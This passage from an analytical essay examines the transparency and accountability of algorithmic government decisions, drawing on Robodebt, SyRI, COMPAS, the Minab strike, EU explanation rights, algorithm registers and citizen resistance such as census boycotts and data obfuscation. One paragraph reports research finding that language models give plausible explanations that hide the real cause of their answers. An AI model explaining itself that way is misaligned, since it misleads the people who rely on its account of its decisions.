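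Recipients compared their letters, and by early 2017 newspapers were explaining the averaging. But the scheme ran until November 2019 because the public couldn't see how weak its legal basis was. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a published ruling, but the government didn't appeal and kept using the method. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded that the method was unlawful, and the department left the firm's advice in draft. The government gave in only when a recipient, Deanna Amato, took it to the Federal Court with the help of a legal aid organization.

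The government had claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It refunded the money, paid A$112 million in a settlement, and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. In 2023, a royal commission, which could question ministers and officials under oath, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

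Robodebt's central calculation was simple arithmetic. Replacing complex models with simple rules therefore won't make automated decisions readable if institutions don't tell people the rules, or if they hide advice that the rules are illegal. Robodebt also shows that people can understand a formula and still need a court to stop its use.

### Agency, vendor and model

In both cases, investigators could at least work out which department was responsible. That is harder when an agency buys a model from a company, because the agency may not know how the model works and the company may not know how the agency uses it.

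Automation can also hide who made the important choices. Cofone and Strandburg argue that it moves discretion "upstream", from the people who decide cases to those who design or buy the system. Amazon, for example, built a tool to screen job applicants and trained it on its past hiring, which had favoured men. The tool disadvantaged women, even though no recruiter had decided to reject any particular woman. To complain, an applicant would have needed to find the people who chose the training data.

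The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, shows that an AI system's part in a decision can remain unclear. The strike killed about 120 children, and a UN mission counted 157 deaths in total. The US military was using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* (roughly, "Pentagon investigators say Palantir's AI was behind it"), a French article on Bloomberg's reporting, lists faulty intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on Maven as contributing causes, though its headline goes further and blames the AI for the strike.

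Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). Both statements could be true, and we still wouldn't know how the school got onto a list of targets, or whether the person who approved the strike had the time and information to question it. The Pentagon may well have records that would settle this, in which case the uncertainty comes from secrecy rather than from anything mysterious about the model.

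Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, expects such problems to get much worse. The article cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who says that governments are reluctant to reveal how they monitor their own citizens and that trade secrecy shields the companies that supply the technology. Veitch also argues that the law can't hold autonomous AI responsible at all, because an AI system isn't a legal person and punishment wouldn't deter it. The first point is plausible and fits the Minab case, but the second seems too strong. The Australian government was legally responsible for the debts it used the Robodebt software to claim, so the law didn't need to punish the software. Courts can also hold an agency responsible for a more autonomous system, as long as the law treats the system's decisions as the agency's own.

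### Another layer of delegation

An official who relies on an AI model adds another layer to the chain of delegation that begins with voters. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) therefore analyses AI using principal-agent theory, which political scientists use to study delegation. Biased training data or a badly specified objective can make a model depart from what its principal wants, even though it doesn't shirk as a lazy official might.

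To see how much information an extra layer could lose, suppose each layer gives the next a yes-or-no report on whether the work was done properly, and each report is right with probability *q*, independently of the others. After *n* reports, the chance that the voters' information is right is:

½ + ½(2*q* − 1)ⁿ

If *q* is 0.9 and the news passes from caseworker to manager, minister, parliament and finally voters, the voters' information is right about 70 percent of the time. Adding a model at the start of the chain makes five reports and lowers the figure to 66 percent. That drop would matter in the earlier example, where the official stopped working once voters' accuracy fell below 70 percent. But voters can skip most of the links if an auditor tests the model directly and publishes the results.

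Wuttke and colleagues identify three ways in which delegating to AI can weaken control. People may be unable to assess how the model reaches its decisions. The government may come to depend on the model because the staff who used to do the work have left. People may also have no effective way to contest the model's decisions. Wuttke and colleagues predict a "failure by success", in which AI works well at first, governments use more of it, and these problems become visible only later.

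An experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom tested how the public might react. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, covering taxes, welfare and bail decisions. Some descriptions had human officials doing the work, others had AI doing it with clear benefits, and the rest had AI doing it with the same benefits and one of the three problems. Participants then rated their trust in government and, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they felt that control over important decisions was slipping away.

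| Who does the work | Trust in government, compared with human officials | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | – | 4.14 |
| AI, with benefits | Higher by 0.5 points | 4.50 |
| AI, with benefits but hard to assess | Lower | 5.43 |
| AI, with benefits but hard to do without | Lower | 5.43 |
| AI, with benefits but hard to contest | Lower | 5.36 |

Efficient AI raised trust from 3.21 to 3.71 but also made people feel less in control. The 95 percent confidence intervals were 0.40 to 0.62 for the increase in trust and 0.24 to 0.48 for the increase in feeling a loss of control. After participants read about any of the three problems, trust fell below its level for human officials, and between 66 and 71 percent of them wanted the government to use less AI.

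The first result is more worrying for accountability, because it suggests people may trust a government more while feeling less able to influence it. The results on the three problems are less surprising, since people who have just read about a serious flaw will usually think less of whatever has it. The study had no version in which human officials were hard to assess or contest, so we can't tell from it whether people object to opaque AI in particular or to opaque government. It also measured immediate reactions to hypothetical cases, and people may feel differently about getting a tax refund in a day than about reading of one in a survey.

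### Using errors to detect self-serving secrecy

Agencies and companies that keep an algorithm secret usually say that people would game it or that competitors would copy it. Either may be true. Taxpayers might game the IRS's rules for choosing audits, for example. But an institution whose system is biased or carelessly built would give the same reasons. Cofone and Strandburg propose a way to tell whether such a reason is valid without seeing inside the system.

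One proposal would require institutions to publish how often a system is wrong, in which direction and for whom. These figures would be almost useless to cheats and competitors. Errors are defined from the point of view of the person judged, so a false negative means someone who deserved a benefit didn't get it, and a false positive means someone got it without deserving it. If both kinds of error are rare in every group, there is little reason to suspect the designers. If errors are common, or fall mainly on one group or in one direction, the institution would have to justify the pattern or disclose more.

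An overall error rate can hide a lot. In their example, a system is wrong 10 percent of the time overall, but 3 percent of the time for Group A and 35 percent for Group B. These figures imply that Group B makes up about 22 percent of the people judged. Among 1,000 applicants, the errors would look like this:

| | Applicants | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 780 | 23 | 3% |
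| Group B | 220 | 77 | 35% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Group B gets more than three quarters of the wrong decisions. An agency that published only the 10 percent figure would be telling the truth, and almost nobody in Group A would have reason to doubt it.

Groups can also have the same error rate but suffer different kinds of error. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants. But in 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, it had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it more often rated white defendants as lower risk.

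The COMPAS case also shows a weakness in the test. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't have both the same meaning and the same pattern of errors for each group. An honest designer may therefore produce a score with an unequal pattern of errors. Cofone and Strandburg can accept this because they treat such a pattern as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of wrongdoing. Someone has to choose between the two kinds of fairness, and the test at least requires the institution to say which it chose and why.

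They also doubt that gaming is as common a problem as institutions claim. Suppose a charity wants committed staff and looks for applicants who have volunteered for ten hours a week for five years. It could safely publish this rule, because hardly anyone would do that much work just to fake commitment. If it accepted a single ten-hour stint instead, applicants could easily game the rule, but the rule would be a poor guide to commitment even if it stayed secret. One exception is when the police identify gang members by watching their hideout, which may be very accurate until the gang hears about it and moves.

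The test's hardest requirement is knowing what the right decision would have been. If Australia's welfare agency had checked Robodebt against its own averaging formula, it would have found almost no errors. But an outside reviewer who checked a random sample against payslips would have found a great many, nearly all in the government's favour. An agency that saves money on every wrongful refusal shouldn't decide what counts as an error.

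### Whether human officials are easier to read

Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will replace officials whom people can question. They add that reviewing the AI's decisions may itself require more AI. Citizens who didn't trust the first system would then have to trust a second, which could be just as hard to read.

The number of decisions alone wouldn't force an agency into this position. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each case, checking a million decisions a year would take about 300 full-time staff. But one person could check a random sample of 1,000 cases in a few months, and that would measure an error rate of 10 percent to within about 2 percentage points. Sampling works when a reviewer can decide a case independently and compare the result with the system's, as with eligibility for childcare benefit. It would miss problems that affect very small groups. It also wouldn't help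 much if an AI wrote an entire tax code, because no reviewer could work out the right answer alone. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly worried about that more distant kind of government, where their argument is much stronger.

Human officials can be hard to read too. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), a study of American asylum decisions, found that Colombians who applied in Miami had a 5 percent chance of success with one judge and 88 percent with another in the same building. Each judge could give reasons for a decision, but those reasons wouldn't have told applicants how much depended on which judge they got.

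People may not know their own reasons either. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and none of them mentioned the position. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar fault in language models. When models were given example questions in which the right answer was always "A", they tended to choose "A" on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. Asking a person or a model to explain a decision is thus an unreliable way to find out why they made it.

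One advantage of software is that we can test it. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect if institutions keep the right records. An auditor could have taken thousands of Dutch benefit applications, changed only the applicant's citizenship, and compared the risk scores. Nobody can do this with a caseworker, who would notice the repetition and probably behave better while being watched. But the auditor would need the version of the model that the authority used and a record of what staff did with its scores.

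Auditors can run such tests only if the institution allows it or a law requires it to. Neither the Dutch tax authority nor Australia's welfare agency gave outsiders this access, and investigators relied heavily on what people had written down or were willing to say. Palmen's memo showed that the tax authority had known it was in the wrong. In Australia, the legal advice and the officials' testimony showed what the government had known about averaging, which no test of the software could have shown. If an agency replaced its lawyers and caseworkers with AI, there might be nobody left to write such a memo. Outsiders might then have no similar evidence unless the agency recorded its AI's warnings and let them read the record.

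## Legal rights to an explanation and public registers of algorithms

Lawmakers have tried two ways to increase the transparency of AI-run systems, in which AI makes or largely determines decisions about people. One requires institutions to give people reasons for the decisions made about them. The other requires institutions to tell the public which systems they use and how those systems work.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

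The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An institution can make such decisions only if it needs them for a contract, a law authorizes them or the person has explicitly agreed. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person express their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

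For years lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which isn't binding by itself. Companies could also try to avoid the rules by splitting a decision between them. A credit agency could say that it only calculated a score, while the lender could say that it didn't know how the score was calculated. In 2023 the EU's highest court closed much of this gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, calculating a score now counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with someone.

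### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled what the institution has to explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

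An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done its duty, although it had told CK nothing new. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
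- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value
- a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the agency had applied the same rule

The EU court ruled that the agency must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. A formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow either. The agency can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The agency must also explain why the score it sent her differed from the real one.

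Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. It also ruled against an Austrian law that generally refused people access when it would reveal a trade secret. But the regulator has to understand what it receives, and *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a regulator can demand transparency and still be unable to tell whether a system is transparent.

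The ruling is weaker on whether people can check what a company tells them. The Vienna court had asked whether CK should get enough information to verify the explanation. The EU court confirmed that she can check her personal data but did not give her the means to test the explanation itself. She had good reason to want them, since the agency had already sent her a misleading score. The ruling came more than five years after her first victory and sent the case back to Vienna. Few people would fight that long over a €10 contract, but courts across the EU must now follow the ruling, so later applicants should have an easier time.

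### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right still depends on a machine having, in effect, made the decision. The EU's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, also lets people ask for an explanation when an organization bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if an official made the final choice. The organization must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. This right would have suited the Dutch childcare cases, where staff investigated parents whom a model had flagged.

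The right to an explanation covers decisions that significantly affect people in ways they think harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, essential services, policing and migration. But *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) explains that a company can judge for itself that a system on the list isn't high-risk, for example because it does only preparatory work. The company must still enter the system in an EU database, though a recent amendment reduced what the entry must contain.

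Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. That may be too pessimistic, since many institutions keep a human in the process and could argue that the GDPR right doesn't cover their decisions, in which case Article 86 could still apply.

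It is unclear when people can start using Article 86. Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect a few days earlier postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing technical standards. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027.

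The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right has formally applied since August 2026. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. An organization could argue that none of its systems legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. If that is correct, nobody can use the right before then. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the 2027 date for high-risk rules but doesn't mention Article 86. Until a court decides, the GDPR is probably the safer basis for requesting an explanation where it applies. The GDPR may change too, since the European Parliament was still considering amendments in August 2026.

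### A system that judges couldn't check

People can use these rights only if they know that someone has made a decision about them. Many people flagged by the Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) did not know they had been. SyRI combined as many as 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits, to find people who might be committing fraud. The government used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. It had no duty to tell people they had been flagged, and it kept the risk model secret so that fraudsters couldn't adapt to it.

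Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. But the government had disclosed neither SyRI's model nor its indicators, so the judges couldn't tell how the system worked or whether it was biased against poor people and immigrants. The law also lacked safeguards that might have made up for this, and the judges concluded that it didn't strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy.

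The court did not find that SyRI discriminated. Secrecy counted against the government, which had to justify the intrusion and couldn't do so without revealing more. In such cases secrecy usually helps the institution, because the people suing can't prove that they were harmed. The government didn't appeal, but in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a wider law, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI", on data-sharing between public bodies and companies.

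### Registers and inventories

Public registers let people find out that a system exists, while an explanation informs only the applicant who receives it. Registers also help people work out which records to request. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the US federal government each have one.

| | Netherlands | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scheme** | Algorithm Register | Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Agency inventories of AI uses |
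| **What an entry contains** | Purpose, legal basis, data, method, human role and risks | A plain summary, then the owner, supplier, data, role in decisions and risks | Purpose, outputs and stage of development, with testing and appeals for high-impact uses |
| **Number of entries** | Several hundred at the end of 2024 | 33 in January 2025 | 3,611 in the 2025 inventory |
| **What reviewers found** | About 5 percent of central government's AI systems were in it | Departments were slow to publish, even after it became mandatory | 15 of 20 agencies had given incomplete or inaccurate information in an earlier round |

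The registers cover different things, so their totals don't show which government is the most open. The Dutch register includes local authorities and simple algorithms that aren't AI. The British standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. An American agency may list software that only summarizes documents, and few of the American entries are for high-impact uses.

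Audits are more informative, because the auditors looked for systems that agencies had left out. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government bodies about their AI and counted 433 systems, nearly all of them missing from the register. Publication was voluntary at the time. The bodies hadn't assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, which means many bodies could not have filled in a useful entry anyway.

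Britain's experience suggests that making publication compulsory isn't enough. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use the standard. That November, the Guardian reported that no department had registered a system since the announcement. The departments faced no obvious penalty for failing to register systems, whereas Estonia's justice ministry could cut agencies off from a register they needed.

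In the United States, a 2023 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) covered about 1,200 AI uses, and agencies have since reported three times as many. But the IRS's internal list was missing some tools, which GAO noticed only because it could question officials and see more than the public can.

Even a complete register entry describes how a system should work, which may differ from how it does work. In 2022 the Dutch auditors examined nine government algorithms in detail and found that six failed basic requirements, such as protecting data or checking for bias. Readers of a register would have struggled to discover this from the agencies' descriptions. A complete entry can also omit separate error rates for different groups, which outsiders would need for the error-pattern test.

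### What AI developers must publish

Some newer laws apply to the companies that build AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires them to publish a safety framework. Both laws require developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

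These documents describe models, not decisions about individuals. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A welfare office could use a model to wrongly refuse thousands of claims, and the developer might have nothing to publish about it.

### What people can do with an explanation

The EU court suggested telling CK how different data would have changed her result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Defenders such as the legal scholar Sandra Wachter like these explanations because ordinary people can understand them and companies can provide them without revealing the model. Others argue that they help people plan. For example, an immigrant refused a residence permit might learn that she needs more savings, and start saving.

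Pamuk accepts that such advice can help people get what they want, but argues that it also gives the institution more power over them. Suppose a child protection agency tells parents that they can get their child back if they move house and have mental health treatment. The parents have little choice but to obey, even if they can't tell why a new house would matter or whether the system is reliable. Human caseworkers also give similar orders, but parents can argue with them.

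Whoever writes the explanation chooses what to include. Suppose an applicant scores 50 and needs 60 to get a loan. Under the lender's formula, she would gain 10 points if she lived in a richer area, were 15 years older, or stayed at her current address for five more years. All three explanations are true, but a lender that mentions only the last gives her something she can act on without drawing attention to its use of her age and neighbourhood. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling limits how selective the lender can be, because it must also let her understand which data it used.

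Pamuk worries that publishing more about the model will leave citizens and officials dependent on experts to interpret it. A common technique builds a simple model that imitates the complex one and shows which factors most influenced a decision. The imitation may be poor, and someone without training may misread it. The experts often work for the companies that built the system, and they would also have to decide what counts as bias, which is partly a political question.

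Pamuk wants officials to justify the whole system instead. They would have to explain what they designed it to achieve, how well they trained it to do that, and who gains or loses from it. One of Pamuk's examples is "Catch and Revoke", an American policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorism and cancelling the visas of those it flags. Officials reportedly cancelled 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. A counterfactual explanation would tell students which phrases to avoid, and this would mostly teach them to censor themselves. It would be more useful to know how officials defined support for terrorism, whose posts they used to train the system, and how many innocent students they were willing to punish to catch one real supporter.

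The best evidence for Pamuk's view comes from Britain, where the government used an algorithm to set school-leaving grades after cancelling exams in 2020. Almost 40 percent of students got lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools did worst. Pamuk argues that the public could connect these results to particular choices because the government had explained its aims, which included limiting grade inflation. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the education department's top civil servant left their posts. Telling each student how to get a better grade would not have revealed the unfairness between schools.

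But technical disclosure helped too. The regulator had published a report of more than 300 pages showing that it relied more on teachers' predictions for small classes, which were more common at private schools. Experts and journalists could explain this to the public within days. Protesters also had an unusual advantage because hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning and could compare them. People whom a welfare agency refuses one at a time may never find each other.

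Counterfactual explanations can also reveal more than Pamuk allows. If CK learned that the agency would have approved her had she been a man, she couldn't use this to improve her score, but it would be excellent evidence in court. And Dutch parents couldn't have learned which document was missing from their file from a justification of the whole system. They needed reasons for their own case to get their money back, but changing the all-or-nothing rule required the public to know about it.

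The law professor Cary Coglianese and his co-author David Lehr argue that American law doesn't require a system's statistical patterns to make intuitive sense. Pamuk agrees about the law but thinks a democracy should require more. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) proposes a compromise for systems whose individual decisions nobody can fully explain. The institution would publish stable principles about what the system is for and what it won't do, send people a short letter of reasons when the stakes are high, and offer an impartial review.

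Abiri mainly asks whether people accept an institution's power as rightful, and a well-written letter might persuade them to accept a bad decision. Reviewing the decision therefore matters most, as long as the reviewer can overturn it and change the rule behind it.

### Whether consultation changes anything

Pamuk wants officials to defend their systems in legislatures, public hearings and citizens' panels. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* gives reasons to doubt that this will achieve much. It analyses 22 documents about three American systems and describes a "legibility trap", in which officials record public participation in forms they can process, such as attendance counts and lists of concerns. Objections to having the system at all don't fit these forms, so they tend to disappear from the record.

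Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model to score the risk that a child will suffer abuse or neglect. Pamuk considers the county remarkably open because it published its methods and commissioned outside evaluations. The county also reported holding six meetings to get input from the community, but the people it named as stakeholders were mostly staff, service providers, advocates, foundations and a judge. None of the documents shows that the families it scored took part. Some families objected to treating poverty as a sign of danger to children, and the official documents don't record anyone considering this objection. Academics still disagree about whether the model is biased, and the county hasn't resolved the question in public.

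The Detroit police bought facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Opponents spoke at several hearings, including Tawana Petty, who pointed out that mostly white cities were banning a racially biased technology that Detroit used on Black residents. The council renewed the contract in 2020. The next year it passed an ordinance that requires a hearing and a vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology, except in emergencies, which the police define themselves.

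These cases show that officials can consult people without giving them any power, but the study relies on documents, which may leave out some of what influenced their decisions. Losing a vote also doesn't prove that nobody listened. A Detroit councillor who supported the contract said that victims of crime wanted the police to have every possible tool, and an elected council may have to choose between groups of residents who disagree. The 2017 purchase is harder to defend because the council had no vote on it.

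Oakland in California did better because residents had won legal powers. Its council can't approve surveillance technology until it has considered the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission, which it can reject, and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. But the commission had trouble getting the information it needed. A 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents it had asked for. Its nine members were volunteers, with no full-time staff to follow up on its requests.

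## How people make themselves hard to read

People who can't make an institution explain itself can still limit what it learns about them. Scott's work on legibility grew out of this subject. Most of his research was about how people in Southeast Asia resisted authority, according to *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech* (Rinehart, 2024). The methods people use differ in how they affect the institution's records.

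| Method | Effect on the record | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | Nobody writes it | Moving to the hills | Losing what the state provides |
| Withhold | It has gaps | Under-reporting a harvest | The rules stay the same |
| Refuse together | Officials can't complete it | Boycotting a census | Fines, and the work of organizing |
| Conceal | The institution can't read it | Encrypting messages | Criminals get the same protection |
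| Pollute | It contains false entries | Sending fake searches | Mistakes that harm other people |

### Leaving and withholding

Scribes in the Mesopotamian city of Uruk began writing around 3300 BCE, which helped the state keep track of people. According to Alston and Carugati, the first evidence of resistance comes almost a thousand years later, when people moved to remote areas to avoid taxes, forced labour and conscription.

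In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), Scott argues that many hill peoples of Southeast Asia descend from people who fled the rice-growing kingdoms in the valleys. Rice suits a tax collector because it grows in fixed fields and ripens all at once. Hill farmers often grew roots such as cassava, which can stay in the ground for a year or more, so an official who wanted a share would have had to find the plot and dig up the crop. They also lived in small groups and moved their fields often. Some historians object that Scott infers people's motives from their crops and customs, which may have had other causes.

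Fleeing meant giving up good farmland and any protection the kingdom offered, and valley armies still raided the hills for slaves. Scott thinks this way of life mostly ended after the Second World War, when roads, aircraft and telephones brought the hills within reach.

People who stay can withhold information and part of what they owe. For *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), Scott lived in a Malaysian rice village where farmers owed a religious tithe on their harvest. Some never registered their land. Others underreported their crop, then handed over even less than they had declared, or mixed the grain with straw and stones. Nobody organized this or protested openly, so the authorities had no leaders to arrest. Scott calls such methods, along with working slowly and pretending not to understand, everyday resistance. They can save poor people a lot of money, but they leave the rule in place, and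 everyone has to keep pretending to respect it.

Withholding information works only when an institution relies on the person to provide it, so it is little use to employees whose wages the tax office already knows.

### Refusing together

West Germany's parliament passed a census law in March 1982 without controversy. A year later, more than 300 local groups were urging people not to comply, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Census divides (and adds) West Germans*. In Exploring Geopolitics' *Introducing Matthew Hannah*, the geographer says the trigger was a paragraph with extremely loose guidelines. The paragraph let officials use people's answers to correct local population registers and pass individual records to other authorities after removing the names.

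Frohman (2012) argues in *Only Sheep Let Themselves Be Counted* that new computers worried people more directly than memories of the Nazis did. Computer scientists told the Federal Constitutional Court that officials could identify people in anonymous records by matching the records against other databases. AI has since made this much easier. Opposition went well beyond the radical left. In a government survey, 45 percent of people disagreed that everyone should fill in the census form, as did about 31 percent of those who supported the governing conservative parties.

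A person who refuses alone gets a fine, and the census is hardly affected. If enough people refuse, the results become unreliable and the state has to fine a large part of the population. The 1983 boycott never got that far, because opponents also went to court, and the judges voted five to three to suspend the count two weeks before it was due to start.

The Federal Constitutional Court gave its final decision on the census in the *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*. It created a right to "informational self-determination", under which people decide in principle who may have their personal data and how others may use it. The state can override this right only for an important public interest, under a clear law, and no further than necessary. The judges allowed the census questions but struck down the rules on correcting registers and passing records to other authorities.

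The court argued that no piece of data is insignificant once computers can link it to others. It also said that people must be able to tell who knows what about them. If they can't, they may stay away from a demonstration or a citizens' group in case officials are keeping a list. It therefore called for independent data protection officers and for duties to inform people and delete data. The judges thought such protection would help the state too, since people who distrust a census may lie in it.

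It's hard to say how much the boycott contributed to the court's ruling. Two lawyers, Maja Stadler-Euler and Gisela Wild, brought one of the main complaints, and the court could have ruled the same way without a protest movement. The newspaper closest to the boycott complained that the suspension had taken away the movement's momentum.

The government tried again in 1987. In a trial census in Stuttgart the year before, about 40 percent of people refused to cooperate fully, according to the Los Angeles Times' *West Germany Can’t Count on Citizenry at Census Time*. Officials also feared that people would give false answers. Frohman describes a bitter, year-long second boycott that the state treated almost like terrorism, but the census went ahead. Germany's next census, in 2011, took most of its information from existing official registers. It caused no major disruption, perhaps partly because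 most residents were not given a form that they could refuse to fill in.

### Encryption and the speed of law

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp use a new key for each message, so a thief who gets one key can read only a small part of a conversation. If the police take a court order to the company, it can give them only scrambled text. To read the messages, the police have to get into one of the phones or compel the sender or recipient to help. A virtual private network (VPN) gives weaker protection because it hides the websites someone visits from their internet provider but not from the VPN company.

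Alston and Carugati argue that such tools can correct the balance between state and citizen faster than law can. Congress took years to limit the bulk collection of phone records, but encryption needed no vote or lawsuit. Since 2013 it has spread to most people's everyday messages, largely because companies built it into their products. People have to persuade the state to provide a legal protection, but if they can install the protection themselves, the state can only decide whether to allow it.

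In their view, the state's decision about whether to tolerate privacy tools is therefore informative. Officials nearly always have reasons to want to see more, so a government that tolerates the tools is keeping a promise it would like to break. This works as a test only if the government could suppress them.

The United States has been much stricter with some of these tools than with others. Officials have repeatedly pressed for access to encrypted messages, but Congress hasn't required it. VPNs are legal, though several states have considered restricting them because people use them to get around age checks. The government has been toughest on tools that hide payments. Tornado Cash, for example, pools cryptocurrency from many users and lets each withdraw it to a new address with no visible link to the deposit. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned the software itself. An appeals court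 ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had no power to do this, and the department lifted the sanctions in March 2025. One of the founders, Roman Storm, was still convicted on one charge that August, and a Dutch court had already sentenced another to more than five years in prison.

Alston and Carugati object that officials and prosecutors made these decisions piecemeal, when legislatures should have debated how much the state may see. They don't say which of the decisions were right.

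Encryption spreads faster than legislation, but a new messaging app, like a new privacy law, usually leaves old records in place. Encryption protects what people say to each other very well, but it can't hide a number plate from a camera or a wage from the tax office.

Some newer tools let an institution check one fact about a person without seeing other details. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, could show that a customer is over 18 without revealing her name or date of birth. This could satisfy both the institution and the customer, though Alston and Carugati worry that institutions will ask for more proofs if each one feels harmless.

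### Polluting the record

In *Obfuscation* (2015), Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum describe how people who can neither refuse to give data nor hide it can add false or confusing data. TrackMeNot, a browser extension that Nissenbaum helped create, sends a search engine random searches along with the user's real ones. The method takes little effort and needs nobody's permission, but it works only if the observer can't tell real entries from fake ones.

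Suppose a record is right with probability *q*, and people replace a fraction *f* of its entries with coin tosses. Its accuracy becomes:

(1 − *f*)*q* + *f*/2

A little obfuscation can leave people worse off, because the institution still acts on the record but makes more mistakes. In the earlier example of the ruler and the farmer, a ruler with a 90 percent accurate signal threatened to evict farmers, and would have stopped if accuracy had fallen below about 84 percent. To lower accuracy that far, 15 percent of the entries in the record would have to be random. If only 10 percent were, the ruler would keep making the threat, and would wrongly evict 2.8 percent of hard-working farmers a year instead of 2 percent.

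*Fawkes* (2020) presents the best-known tool for corrupting the data that facial recognition models train on. The tool is free, and people had downloaded it 500,000 times by April 2021. It makes tiny changes to someone's photos before they post them. The photos still look normal to people, but a model trained on them learns to associate the person with features their face doesn't have. When a security camera later captures the real face, the model should fail to recognize it.

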